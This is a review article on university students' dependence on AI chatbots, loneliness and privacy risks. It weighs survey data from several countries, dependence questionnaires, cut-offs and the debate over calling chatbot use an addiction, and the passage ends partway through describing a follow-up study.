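# Dependence, social isolation and loss of privacy in university students' use of AI chatbots

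## How students use chatbots and how harm from them is studied

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text how to continue a passage plausibly. University students use chatbots mostly for coursework, such as having a theorem explained, an article shortened or an essay corrected, but also for comfort after a bad day. Heavy use raises concerns that students will come to depend on them, have less contact with other people and lose control of the personal information they type in.

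General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle many kinds of tasks. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, play a friend, a partner or a character. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that people on Character.AI talk to fictional figures, romantic partners, mentors, therapists and personas that users have written.

The division describes the products better than how people use them. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and categorized how 331 continuing users described their relationship with chatbots. In the first survey, 44% described a tool, assistant or system and 40% a supportive companion, and nearly half of the 331 mentioned more than one kind of use.

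### What students say they do

The most detailed British figures come from *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), published in March 2026 by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. The polling company Savanta questioned 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025, and the researchers weighted the answers by gender, type of institution, year of study and similar traits to match the student population. Some 95% had used AI in at least one way that academic year, up from 66% in the 2024 survey. Almost as many, 94%, had used it for assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier.

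The 95% figure covers more than chatbots, because the list of uses included Google Translate, Grammarly and automatic captions on YouTube. Only 56% ticked "generating text", the option that had ChatGPT as its example. The 94% figure is a better guide to chatbot use, because the researchers defined generative AI for that question with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples, although they counted anyone who had ever used it for assessed work. Students most often used AI to explain a concept (61%) or summarise an article (49%), and 12% had put AI-written text straight into an assignment. The survey's sponsor, Kortext, has a commercial interest in the subject because it makes an AI tool for working with textbooks, which the questionnaire named as an example.

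Far fewer students reported personal use. About 15% had used AI "for friendship, company, advice or tackling loneliness", an option that covers both a student who asked one question about a tenancy and a student who talks to a chatbot every night. Fewer students chose the separate options for AI counselling and therapy.

Stephenson and Armstrong also asked students how generative AI affects their loneliness. 59% said it made no difference, 21% said it left them less lonely (4% significantly so) and 20% said it left them lonelier (5% significantly so). The one-point gap between the last two groups is well within the survey's margin of error of about three points. The answers did not seem to depend on how often a student felt lonely in general.

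More students reported an effect on their loneliness than reported using AI for company, so at least a quarter of the sample must have reported the first without the second. Students' comments elsewhere in the questionnaire suggest how using AI for ordinary coursework could affect loneliness. One wrote that AI "encourages people to study alone". Another had stopped going to the library or talking to others for research, and felt their social skills were getting worse. Some finished their reading sooner and spent the extra time with friends. A small number did use AI for company, and one wrote, "I converse when I feel lonely."

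Chinese students appear much more willing to confide in AI, at least in a poll for the newspaper China Youth Daily. *AI进入大学生社交圈* ("AI enters university students' social circles"; 刘, 程 and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,078 valid questionnaires from young people, most of them students. About 23% said that they often chat with AI and confide in it without holding anything back, and a further 20% share most of their worries. Another 34% chat occasionally and keep to shallow matters, 21% rarely go beyond simple exchanges, and 2% never chat or confide. When social or emotional problems come up, 74% ask AI for advice.

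Their reasons were more often convenience and embarrassment than having no one to talk to. More than half (53%) said AI is available at any hour, and 46% said they have private thoughts they would be ashamed to tell a friend. Only 16% said they had no suitable friend to confide in. One interviewee, preparing for postgraduate entrance exams, used AI three to five times a week, sometimes to look things up and sometimes for comfort.

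For *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed 1,003 students at four-year US colleges through College Pulse, a company that runs a standing survey panel of students. Dartmouth (2026), the college that funded the work, says that the survey ran from 10 to 23 September 2026 and that the researchers weighted the results to represent students nationally. Learning again came first, with 61% using AI to explain difficult concepts. *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (Whitford, 2026) reports that 55% would never trust AI with personal or social decisions.

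### Why the percentages do not line up

The British, Chinese and American surveys used different questions, so their figures cannot be used to compare how attached students are to chatbots. The British figure of 15% comes from students ticking uses on a list. The 43% of Chinese respondents who confide most or all of their worries were choosing among five descriptions of themselves, each of which combined how often they chat with how much they reveal. The American question was about trust, and a student can distrust a chatbot's judgement and still confide in it.

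The samples differ as much as the questions. A margin of error of three points reflects chance in who is sampled, and for a sample of about a thousand it is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of people. The same formula would give the Chinese poll a similar margin, but it would mean little because 刘 and colleagues describe no selection method or weighting, and people who like talking to AI may have been more likely to answer. Weighting only partly corrects this problem in the other two surveys. It can adjust for too few men or first-year students, but not for too many AI enthusiasts within each group.

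Small changes in the wording of survey questions change the results, even within one country. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* reports that 57% of US students use AI for coursework at least weekly, including about one in five who use it daily. Those figures come from a survey of 3,801 members of an opt-in online panel in October 2025. Axios' *College AI use spikes* (2026) cites another survey of 1,038 students, in which 85% had used generative AI for coursework in the past 12 months. The two figures can both be correct, because many students may use AI at some point in a year but not every week.

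Personal use is even harder to measure. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) uses narrow wording. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts 27% of all US adults as social, emotional or personal users, but it includes amusing oneself among those uses.

All these numbers also depend on students answering honestly. Only 8% of the American students said that they paste AI text into assignments with little editing, while 50% said that their peers do. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon suspect that some students will not admit to cheating, but say that students may also overestimate how much others cheat or describe the worst case they have seen. Students could find it just as awkward to admit to late-night conversations with a chatbot about a break-up. If so, surveys undercount these conversations, and researchers cannot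 tell from the answers by how much.

### Telling the harms apart

Dependence means reliance on a chatbot that a person finds hard to reduce, or that leaves them less able to manage without it. Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence, because a student who has a chatbot explain statistics for an hour a day may stop easily after the exam, while another who uses one once a fortnight may be unable to start an essay without it. Researchers have therefore written questionnaires to measure dependence, many of them adapted from research on addiction. Addiction is a stronger, clinical claim that a person has lost control of their use and continues despite serious harm, and whether it applies to chatbots is disputed.

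Self-reports are only a rough guide to dependence. Half of the respondents surveyed by 刘 and colleagues called themselves slightly but not seriously dependent on AI in their social lives, but each respondent decided what "dependent" meant. In the same survey, 16% said that AI is the first thing they think of consulting when a social problem arises.

WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) distinguishes loneliness, the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the social connections a person wants and those they have, from social isolation, the objective lack of enough connections. A student can therefore be lonely in a crowded hall of residence, or isolated but content while working alone with a chatbot all day.

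A chatbot might therefore make students feel less lonely even as they become more isolated. Researchers worry most about displacement, in which chatbot use replaces contact with other people. To detect it, they have to measure how much time students spend with others, not just how lonely they feel. Loneliness is also common among young people for reasons unrelated to chatbots. According to WHO figures, between 17% and 21% of people aged 13 to 29 feel lonely.

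A single message that contains a diagnosis or a friend's secret may be enough to cause a loss of privacy, however little time the student spends using chatbots, and the student may never notice any harm. What happens to the message depends largely on the account. A personal account, free or paid, comes under the company's consumer terms, whereas a university account comes under a contract between the university and the supplier. Only 38% of the British undergraduates said that their institution provides AI tools. Few seem put off by the risk, with 18% giving poor protection of their data as a reason to use AI less, down from 23% a year earlier. Surveys can record what students disclose and what worries them, but researchers have to examine terms of service, settings and contracts to find out what happens to the data.

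### How researchers look for cause and effect

The simplest design is the one-off survey, in which researchers question a group once and look for relationships between the answers. For *Loneliness and problematic use of conversational artificial intelligence among college students* (2026), Li, Shi and colleagues gave 400 undergraduates at one university in western China a loneliness questionnaire and a short scale of problematic use, which covers signs such as preoccupation with the chatbot. Course instructors helped distribute the link, and the sample was whoever responded, 70% of them male. Lonelier students tended to score higher on problematic use, with a correlation of 0.41, where 0 means no straight-line relation between two scores and 1 means a perfect one in which both rise together. The square of 0.41 is about 0.17, so differences in loneliness statistically account for about 17%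 of the differences in problematic use.

Researchers often give such results in standard deviations, which measure how far people's scores typically lie from the average. In this sample, the standard deviation for loneliness was about 4 points on a scale from 8 to 32. A correlation of 0.41 means that students one standard deviation lonelier than average scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on problematic use, or about 1.7 points on a scale from 6 to 30. With this unit, researchers can compare studies that use different questionnaires, but the size of a difference is harder to judge, so converting back to points is useful where the figures allow it.

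That correlation does not show which came first. A first-year student with high scores on both scales may have arrived knowing nobody and begun talking to a chatbot in the evenings. Or the student may have first used the chatbot for coursework, stopped going to a study group because the chatbot was quicker, and lost touch with the group. A third possibility is that social anxiety kept the student away from classmates and also made a chatbot attractive, in which case taking the chatbot away might leave the student as lonely as before. Li and colleagues put loneliness first in their statistical model on theoretical grounds, and acknowledge that data from a single moment cannot establish the order.

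A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see whether heavy use comes before or after a rise in loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports on a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Both processes may be at work, but the researchers call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

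*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 1,200 students at four Chinese colleges three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were slightly less lonely at the third, after adjustment for earlier loneliness and depressive symptoms. One standard deviation more support was associated with a loneliness score 0.92 points lower on a scale from 8 to 32, a little less than the effect of changing one of the eight answers from "sometimes" to "rarely". Between the first and second surveys, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

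Showing that one change came before another does not prove that the first caused the second. Students who feel supported by chatbots may differ in lasting ways from those who do not, and Hu's model for separating these differences from changes within each student did not produce stable results. Losing participants during a study can also bias its findings. Hu kept 80% of the original sample, but Zhang and colleagues began with 1,182 Character.AI users and had 439 a year later. If those who left had grown bored with the platform or were doing badly, the remaining 439 would give a skewed picture of the effects of a year of use.

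A randomized experiment deals with lasting differences between students by assigning them to activities at random. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Because random assignment made the groups alike at the start, apart from random variation, a later difference in loneliness between them can be attributed to the activity.

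An experiment's result holds only for the comparison that the researchers set up. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week experiment with 981 people and separately measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. They assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, and found no significant effect of either. They did not assign anyone to go without a chatbot, so the experiment provides little evidence on how chatting compares with not chatting. Experiments of two or four weeks are also short compared with a three-year degree, and researchers cannot randomly assign students to years of heavy use. Evidence on lasting harm therefore has to come mainly from panel studies, which follow the same people over time.

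## What counts as dependence and how it is measured

In a typical dependence questionnaire, students rate how well each statement in a list describes them. Researchers add up the ratings, but they have no medical diagnosis to compare the total with. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, notes that neither of the two main manuals of mental disorders recognizes a disorder of chatbot use. The American manual, DSM-5-TR, includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more research. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, includes both gambling and gaming disorder.

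### From signs of addiction to statements about chatbots

Addiction researchers commonly look for six signs: preoccupation, tolerance, withdrawal, mood change, conflict and relapse. The table below pairs each sign with a slightly shortened statement about chatbots. Three statements come from the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, as worded for young adults in the United States in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026). Two are English renderings of statements from the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, which *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, 2026) translated into Spanish. The statement about relapse comes from a six-item scale used in *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*.

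| Sign | Meaning in addiction research | Statement about chatbots | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | The activity fills a person's thoughts | Thoughts about AI chatbots constantly linger in my mind | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | I spend more and more time using AI chatbots | AI Chatbot Dependence Scale |
| Withdrawal | Going without causes distress | I would feel anxious or uncomfortable if I could not use AI chatbots | AI Chatbot Dependence Scale |
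| Mood change | The person does it to feel better | I turn to AI chatbots to relieve helplessness or anxiety | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale |
| Conflict | It damages or crowds out other parts of life | I have lost interest in things I used to enjoy | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale |
| Relapse | Attempts to cut down fail | I have tried to cut down without success | Six-item problematic use scale |

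Some signs of gambling addiction apply to chatbot use better than others. A failed attempt to cut down means much the same in both cases, but tolerance is harder to apply. A gambler with tolerance needs bigger bets to feel the same excitement, whereas a student may spend more time with a chatbot each month simply because the coursework has become harder or a lecturer has started to allow chatbots.

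Researchers had already adapted many of the scales for several other technologies before applying them to AI. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found questionnaires adapted from scales for social media, smartphones, mobile apps and computers. For one study of the companion chatbot Replika, researchers took seven items from a fast-food addiction scale.

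### The main scales

Yu, Chen and Yang published the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale in 2024, after testing it on 1,040 adults in Taiwan. According to Dagnino and colleagues, the scale is based on the criteria for internet gaming disorder. People rate each of its 11 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), so totals range from 11 to 44. Besides the statements in the table, the scale covers opening a chatbot without meaning to, losing sleep, putting off necessary tasks and hiding the extent of use from family, friends or therapists.

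Vasiliu reports that the Taiwanese answers were consistent with one another and stable when people took the questionnaire again. People with higher scores spent longer on ChatGPT and had more symptoms of depression. Higher scores mean more severe problematic use, but Vasiliu mentions no score at which use becomes a problem.

A Turkish version of the scale had weaker results, although the answers were again consistent. For *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026) gave it to 301 adults, with five answer options instead of four. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to different items go together and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91.

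Tiring and İslamoğlu then used confirmatory factor analysis to test whether a single underlying trait could explain the pattern of answers. By common rules of thumb, the fit index (CFI) should be at least 0.90 and the error measure (RMSEA) no more than about 0.08. The Turkish results were well outside both limits, with a CFI of 0.819 and an RMSEA of 0.178, yet they concluded that the scale was valid. They also relied on its correlation with another AI dependence questionnaire, but the correlation shows only that the two questionnaires overlap, and both could be measuring enthusiasm for AI rather than dependence.

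The extra answer option also means that researchers cannot compare raw scores from the two versions. A score of 40 is close to the maximum of 44 on the original scale, but well below the maximum of 55 on the Turkish one.

The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale is shorter. It has eight statements, each answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 8 to 56. Its developers took candidate items from earlier technology scales and from interviews. Barrios and colleagues had two people translate it into Spanish and a third translate it back into English to check the meaning. The team then recruited 200 students in Santa Rosa del Aguaray, a regional centre in northern Paraguay, through universities, social media and messaging apps between October and December 2025.

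The average total was 21.84 (standard deviation 10.6), or about 2.7 per statement, which is on the "disagree" side of the midpoint. "Strongly disagree" was the most common answer to each of the eight statements. Students used chatbots mainly to resolve academic doubts (59.5%) or write assignments (16%), and only 5% named emotional support as their main purpose.

The Spanish version did better in the statistical tests than the Turkish ChatGPT scale. Its alpha was 0.83 and its CFI 0.994, although its RMSEA of 0.081 was just over the limit Barrios and colleagues had set as acceptable. These tests show that students' answers to the eight statements were related. Eight statements about liking football would probably pass too, so the results don't show that the scale measures harmful dependence.

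A better test is whether students with high scores are worse off. Barrios and colleagues found little sign that they are. Dependence scores had a correlation of 0.07 with anxiety and 0.10 with depressive symptoms, both too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Students who screened positive for anxiety scored about three points higher on dependence than the others, but anxiety no longer predicted dependence once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, type of university and field of study. High scores could still be linked to other harms, such as lost sleep or missed deadlines, which the study did not measure.

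Barrios and colleagues treat the score as a matter of degree because the scale has no clinical cut-off. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, which uses the same eight items, also interprets scores as the degree of reliance, not as evidence of addiction.

Longer scales for students separate different kinds of dependence. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, drew on interviews and theories of problematic internet use to write 20 items for Chinese college students, grouped into uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impacts. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* uses a 22-item scale with separate scores for emotional, functional and cognitive dependence and for loss of control. A student who hands almost all academic tasks to AI because it is faster scores high on functional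 dependence, and one who keeps failing to cut back scores high on loss of control. Researchers can tell these students apart if they report the four scores, not just the total.

### How a daily user can score high without distress

A single total can hide this difference. Take two imaginary students who fill in the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale. Ana studies engineering and uses a chatbot every day to check code and work through problem sets, then closes it at dinner and goes out with friends. Luis uses one less for his studies, but he panics when it is unavailable and would rather talk to it than to anyone he knows. Their answers might look like this:

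| Statement (shortened) | Ana | Luis |
|---|---|---|
| I would feel anxious or uncomfortable without chatbots | 1 | 7 |
| I need to open a chatbot before I start work | 6 | 3 |
| Without chatbots, I would find it hard to get the information I need | 6 | 3 |
| I seek their help even with tasks I could easily do alone | 6 | 3 |
| I prefer time with chatbots to other people or activities | 1 | 6 |
| I keep chatbots open in the background | 7 | 1 |
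| I spend more and more time using chatbots | 5 | 6 |
| Life without chatbots would be uncomfortable | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | **36** | **36** |

Both students score 36, about 1.3 standard deviations above the Paraguayan average. Ana gets 25 of her points from four statements about how she works: opening a chatbot first, finding information with it, using it for easy tasks and leaving it open. Luis gets most of his from distress and from preferring the chatbot to people. Ana may still have a problem if she cannot pass an exam without a chatbot, but the questionnaire does not measure this.

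Whether Ana and Luis count as dependent depends on the cut-off. A researcher could choose a total of 24, which means an average answer of 3, or 32, which means an average answer at the midpoint of 4. A stricter researcher might require 40, an average of 5. Ana and Luis would both count as dependent under the two lower cut-offs but not under the highest. If scores followed a bell curve with the Paraguayan average and standard deviation, about 42% of students would count as dependent at a cut-off of 24, 17% at 32 and 4% at 40. The real scores bunch towards the low end, so these shares are approximate.

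Another common approach is to classify students as dependent if they score more than one standard deviation above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, this will always label about 16% of students as dependent, however well or badly they are doing.

Researchers can justify a cut-off by comparing scores with an independent diagnosis. Barrios and colleagues screened for depression with two questions whose combined score ranges from 0 to 6, and counted 3 or more as positive. Earlier research had found that this threshold identifies about 83% of people with major depression and correctly rules it out in about 92% of those without it. Researchers cannot check a chatbot dependence scale this way until clinicians agree on what they would be diagnosing.

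Even a cut-off that good would mislabel many students if dependence were uncommon. Suppose 50 students in a group of 1,000 were dependent. A scale as accurate as the depression questions would correctly flag about 42 of them, but it would also flag 76 of the other 950, so most students with a positive result would not be dependent.

### Estimates of how many students are dependent

Published estimates of dependence use different scales, cut-offs and populations. Vasiliu cites a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe in which 32.7% showed addictive patterns of use. Vasiliu also cites a study of Chinese adolescents, about 13 years old on average, that put AI dependence at 17% at first and 24% after a semester. The number of participants fell from 5,057 to 3,843 between the two surveys, so some of the rise may reflect who dropped out.

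Surveys that ask people directly whether they are dependent give different figures. In a survey by Milton and colleagues, about a quarter of young Americans called themselves dependent. A larger share of respondents to the China Youth Daily poll called themselves slightly dependent. None of these figures is a sound estimate of how many university students are harmfully dependent on chatbots, because none uses an agreed and tested definition of harm.

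### Young adults who call themselves dependent

Milton and colleagues wanted to know whether the scales match what users mean by dependence. Between June and August 2025 they surveyed 290 people in the US aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and an internal newsletter for interns. Participants first described in their own words what dependence on a chatbot meant and how it showed in behaviour, and then said whether they felt dependent. They also answered items from several existing scales.

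Of the 290 respondents, 74 agreed somewhat or strongly that they were dependent. Yet even this group mostly disagreed with the items meant to detect dependence. On a scale from 1 (strongest disagreement) to 4, their median answer was 2 for relying too much on chatbots and for feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without them. It was 1 for having tried and failed to spend less time on chatbots and for finding it hard to control their use. One exception was becoming fully absorbed while using a chatbot, where their median was 3, compared with 1 in the rest of the sample.

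People who felt more dependent tended to agree more with many of the scales' items. The correlation was 0.44 for the item about relying too much. The scales could therefore partly rank people by how dependent they felt, but a cut-off at the midpoint would have missed most of those who called themselves dependent.

In their own accounts, participants described dependence in terms of three things:

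- **Chronic use** meant turning to a chatbot first and for almost everything. One participant could not start a project without brainstorming with AI.
- **Efficiency** meant using it to save time, even when this changed the person's own role. A programmer who used to write code now mostly reviewed what the chatbot had written.
- **Delegation** meant handing over learning, decisions or the handling of emotions. Some participants had a chatbot do their schoolwork, and one felt a need to consult it before making any decision.

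Many also felt their own abilities were fading. One wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot", though they knew they could learn new things without it.

The self-described dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, but the typical session length was the same. Only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for reasons related to companionship. Dependence had mostly developed from using chatbots for practical tasks, and scales built around craving and distress may not measure this kind of dependence well.

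Milton and colleagues conclude that researchers should base new measures on users' own experience. That may be right, but the mismatch may have another explanation. People often say they depend on something when they mean only that they find it very useful, and the questionnaire itself included the example of some people being "dependent" on glasses to see. Some of the 74 may have had a problem that the scales missed and others no problem at all, but the study cannot show how many were in each group because it did not measure grades, sleep or daily functioning independently. The researchers also removed overlapping items from the scales, so they did not test every scale in its original form.

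### The dispute over the word addiction

Researchers who speak of addiction can cite users with its familiar signs. Dagnino and colleagues found several studies that reported tolerance, withdrawal or compulsive use. In one of these, a 2023 study of emotional attachment to companion chatbots, Xie, Pentina and Hancock also found preoccupation, tolerance and withdrawal. Vasiliu reports that students in the Zimbabwean survey checked AI compulsively, failed to cut down and kept using it despite seeing the damage to their studies.

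Vasiliu also describes what happened when the company behind Replika removed its erotic role-play. Reddit users expressed grief, anger and distress, which Vasiliu compares to withdrawal. The comparison is suggestive, but people also grieve when a friend moves away, and forum posts come from those with the strongest feelings. A clinical case gives clearer evidence of harm. A man of 50 spent about two hours a day with five virtual lovers he had created in ChatGPT, and his sleep and work suffered. He began to improve within ten days, after agreeing with his psychiatrist to replace them with two sisterly characters and leave out love themes. This case shows that such harm can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how common it is among students.

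Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux made the opposing case in 2025 in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*. As Dagnino and colleagues summarize it, they object that people can show signs borrowed from addiction research without any real impairment in their lives. Milton and colleagues cite the same paper on the risk of treating ordinary chatbot use as a disorder. A student may think about a chatbot often, use it more each term and be annoyed when it goes down, and still pass exams, sleep well and see friends. Other researchers made the same objection in 2017 to the growing list of supposed behavioural addictions.

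Dagnino and colleagues largely share this concern. They argue that much of what researchers label AI dependence may be "adaptive delegation", in which people hand over routine mental work much as they do with calculators and search engines. In their view, use becomes a problem when it causes impairment, loss of control or distress. Many scales do not measure these separately. One includes the item "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", which a student could agree with simply because ChatGPT works well.

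Addiction scales can also miss problems. Unlike a gambling machine, a chatbot can respond to its user's mood, sympathize, agree and adapt. Dagnino and colleagues argue that items about tolerance and withdrawal are poor at detecting people who come to prefer a chatbot to human company. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has one item about this preference, but it contributes at most seven of the 56 points.

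Researchers also disagree about what the terms mean. One 2025 study states that AI dependency is now being recognized as a form of behavioural addiction, while another from the same year treats dependence as generally milder than addiction. Vasiliu arranges the terms as a pyramid, with problematic use at the bottom, dependence in the middle and addiction at the top. But Vasiliu defines problematic use by impairment or distress and says that dependence need not involve clear impairment. Ana might therefore count as dependent without meeting the definition of problematic use, which Vasiliu ranks as milder.

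On present evidence, addiction may describe a small number of people who have lost control of their use and are suffering serious harm. Not everyone with a high score belongs to this group, and the scales cannot be used to determine how many students do.

### What the research has not measured

Dagnino and colleagues searched two large databases in July 2025, before Milton and colleagues or Barrios and colleagues had published. They chose 37 studies from 1,664 records. Twenty involved college or university students, and 17 came from China, so pressures particular to Chinese education may have shaped the results. Nearly all relied on surveys, and most questioned people only once. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies because they aimed to map the field.

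One review found that eight studies never defined the problem they were investigating. Others measured something different from what they had defined. Some set out to study emotional dependence but used questionnaire items about addiction, and only three measured attachment to the chatbot itself. In one scale, the items labelled "functional dependence" mostly reflected trust in the chatbot's answers. Researchers also used scales for purposes they had not originally been tested for. Two studies of "AI dependence" may therefore have examined quite different things.

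*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* calls for scales that separate frequent use from impairment and distress, and for tests of whether high scores are associated with real difficulties in daily life. It also recommends that researchers compare existing scales before writing new ones. Chat logs would help because they record how often and for how long a student uses a chatbot, without relying on the student's memory. But they would not show whether the student could have stopped, so researchers also need to see what happens when students try to cut down.

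## How heavy use becomes hard to give up

Researchers often explain dependence on chatbots as a habit that reinforces itself. For example, a student who does not know how to begin an essay becomes anxious and asks a chatbot for an outline. She has one within a minute and feels better. The next time she is stuck, she remembers the relief and opens the chatbot sooner. Meanwhile, she gets less practice at starting essays alone or asking a classmate for help, so both come to seem slower and more unpleasant.

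Loneliness could start the same cycle. A student who feels alone one evening talks to a chatbot, feels better for an hour, and is a little less likely to message a friend the next time. Socially anxious students may find chatbots particularly tempting because, as *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* points out, they are available on demand, let users set the pace of the conversation and do not directly judge them.

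Clinicians see a similar pattern in anxiety disorders. Anxious people often ask others for reassurance, which calms them briefly but reinforces their distress in the long run. Friends who are asked the same question repeatedly will eventually lose patience or need to sleep. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, a 2026 case report, raises the concern that AI may change this pattern because it is always available.

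Each step is plausible, but a student could leave the cycle at any point. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to explain regression may learn it and stop asking. To show that the cycle is real, researchers need evidence that each step leads to the next and that the last step makes the first more likely.

### The I-PACE model

Most studies of how students become dependent use a framework from addiction research called I-PACE (Interaction of Person-Affect-Cognition-Execution), in which personal traits, emotion, thinking and self-control act together. The psychologist Matthias Brand and colleagues proposed it in 2016 to explain addictive use of online games, gambling, pornography, shopping and social networks. Brand, Wegmann and colleagues extended it to offline addictive behaviour in 2019, in *The Interaction of Person-Affect-Cognition-Execution (I-PACE) model for addictive behaviors*.

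The model starts with traits that make a person more vulnerable to addiction, such as depression, social anxiety, impulsivity or bad experiences in early childhood. For addiction to develop, something must also trigger an urge, such as a bad mood or the sight of a game. In the early stages, a person with good self-control can often resist the urge. Someone who gives in and feels pleasure or relief expects the activity to help again, and may begin to use it as a general way of coping with emotions.

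In later stages, the response becomes more automatic. Brand and colleagues propose that relief from bad feelings becomes more important than pleasure, and that self-control weakens most when the person meets their particular trigger. If this applies to chatbots, a student could be disciplined about sleep, money and exercise and still open one without thinking whenever an assignment looks difficult.

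By 2026 researchers had used the model to study several groups of students, including those in *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* and *The relationship between challenge-hindrance stressors and AI dependence among art students*. But the model was built for activities that people do mostly for pleasure or escape, and coursework is not one of them. Kong, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *From cognitive need to problematic use* that finishing a task and being spared mental effort can be as rewarding as playing a game.

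That may be true, but people also go back to a good dictionary because it helped them last time, without being dependent on it. The model is also so broad that almost any link between AI dependence and personality, mood or stress would fit it, so finding such a link does little to test whether the cycle exists.

### Stress, confidence and expectations

In 2024, Zhang, Zhao and Zhou published an early student study based on I-PACE, using answers from 300 university students in South Korea who had used ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *AI addiction*, the researchers had expected students with little confidence in their academic ability to be more dependent on AI, but found only an indirect link, with no significant direct one. Less confident students reported more academic stress, more stressed students expected more from AI, and students with higher expectations were more dependent.

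The harms that students most often associated with AI dependence were laziness (113 mentions) and reduced creativity (112), compared with 67 mentions of the spread of false information. These are students' opinions, since the researchers did not test whether anyone had become lazier or less creative.

*The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI dependence among college students*, a 2026 survey of 428 Chinese students, also found that less confident students reported more stress and more dependence. Unlike the Korean survey, it found a direct link between confidence and dependence.

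The Korean survey questioned students only once, so it cannot show that low confidence came before dependence. Letting a chatbot write every outline for a year may itself make a student less confident. In *When cognitive offloading becomes dependence* (2026), stress leads to AI dependence, dependence lowers confidence, and lower confidence leads to burnout and anxiety. Both orders are consistent with a cycle in which low confidence and dependence reinforce each other.

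### Escape and company as motives

Chen, Miao and Yang (2026) compared more possible causes in *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors*, a *Behavioral Sciences* study of 1,258 Chinese university students, three-quarters of them women. The researchers measured personality, confidence, depression, social anxiety and childhood adversity, along with four motives for using AI: escape, social contact, practical help and entertainment. They then used four machine-learning methods to find which of these best predicted scores on a five-item dependence scale.

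Escape motives, social motives and social anxiety were the main predictors of dependence. In a conventional regression, each extra point on the escape scale (3 to 12) was associated with 0.46 more points on the dependence scale (5 to 20). Depression and general confidence did not help predict dependence once the researchers accounted for the other factors. Students in earlier years of study tended to score higher on dependence.

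The average student scored 10.3 out of 12 for practical motives and only 5.7 for escape. It seems that most students use AI to get work done, and that those who also use it to get away from their problems are more likely to feel dependent.

The predictions were weak, however. Chen and colleagues built their models on 80% of the students and tested them on the other 20%. The best model explained only 17% of the differences in dependence within the test group. Another explained 85% of the differences in the first group but only 15% in the test group, so it had mostly learned quirks of particular students. A university could not use such a model to identify students likely to become dependent.

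The study cannot show that escape motives cause dependence, because the students answered all the questions in one sitting. The measures of escape motives and dependence may also partly overlap, because using AI to escape problems is close to mood change, one of the six signs of addiction. Chen and colleagues suggest that students who use AI to escape want relief from loneliness, but they did not measure loneliness.

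A study by Huang and colleagues that followed adolescents over time gives better evidence about whether distress or dependence comes first. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI* summarises the study as finding that anxiety and depression predicted a later increase in AI dependence, mainly in those who used AI for escape or social contact. But according to Chen and colleagues, dependence did not predict later mental health problems. This supports the part of the cycle in which distress leads to reliance, but not the part in which reliance leads to more distress.

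### Two studies that followed students over time

Kong and colleagues surveyed students at one Chinese university at the start of a semester and again four weeks later. Of the 580 who answered the first survey, 452 gave usable answers to both. The first survey covered how much students enjoy effortful thinking and how much relief and satisfaction they feel when AI solves a difficult assignment. The second covered problematic use, academic stress and whether students used AI mainly to avoid difficult tasks. In the second survey, students also rated their own ability to judge AI's answers and use them ethically, which the researchers called AI literacy.

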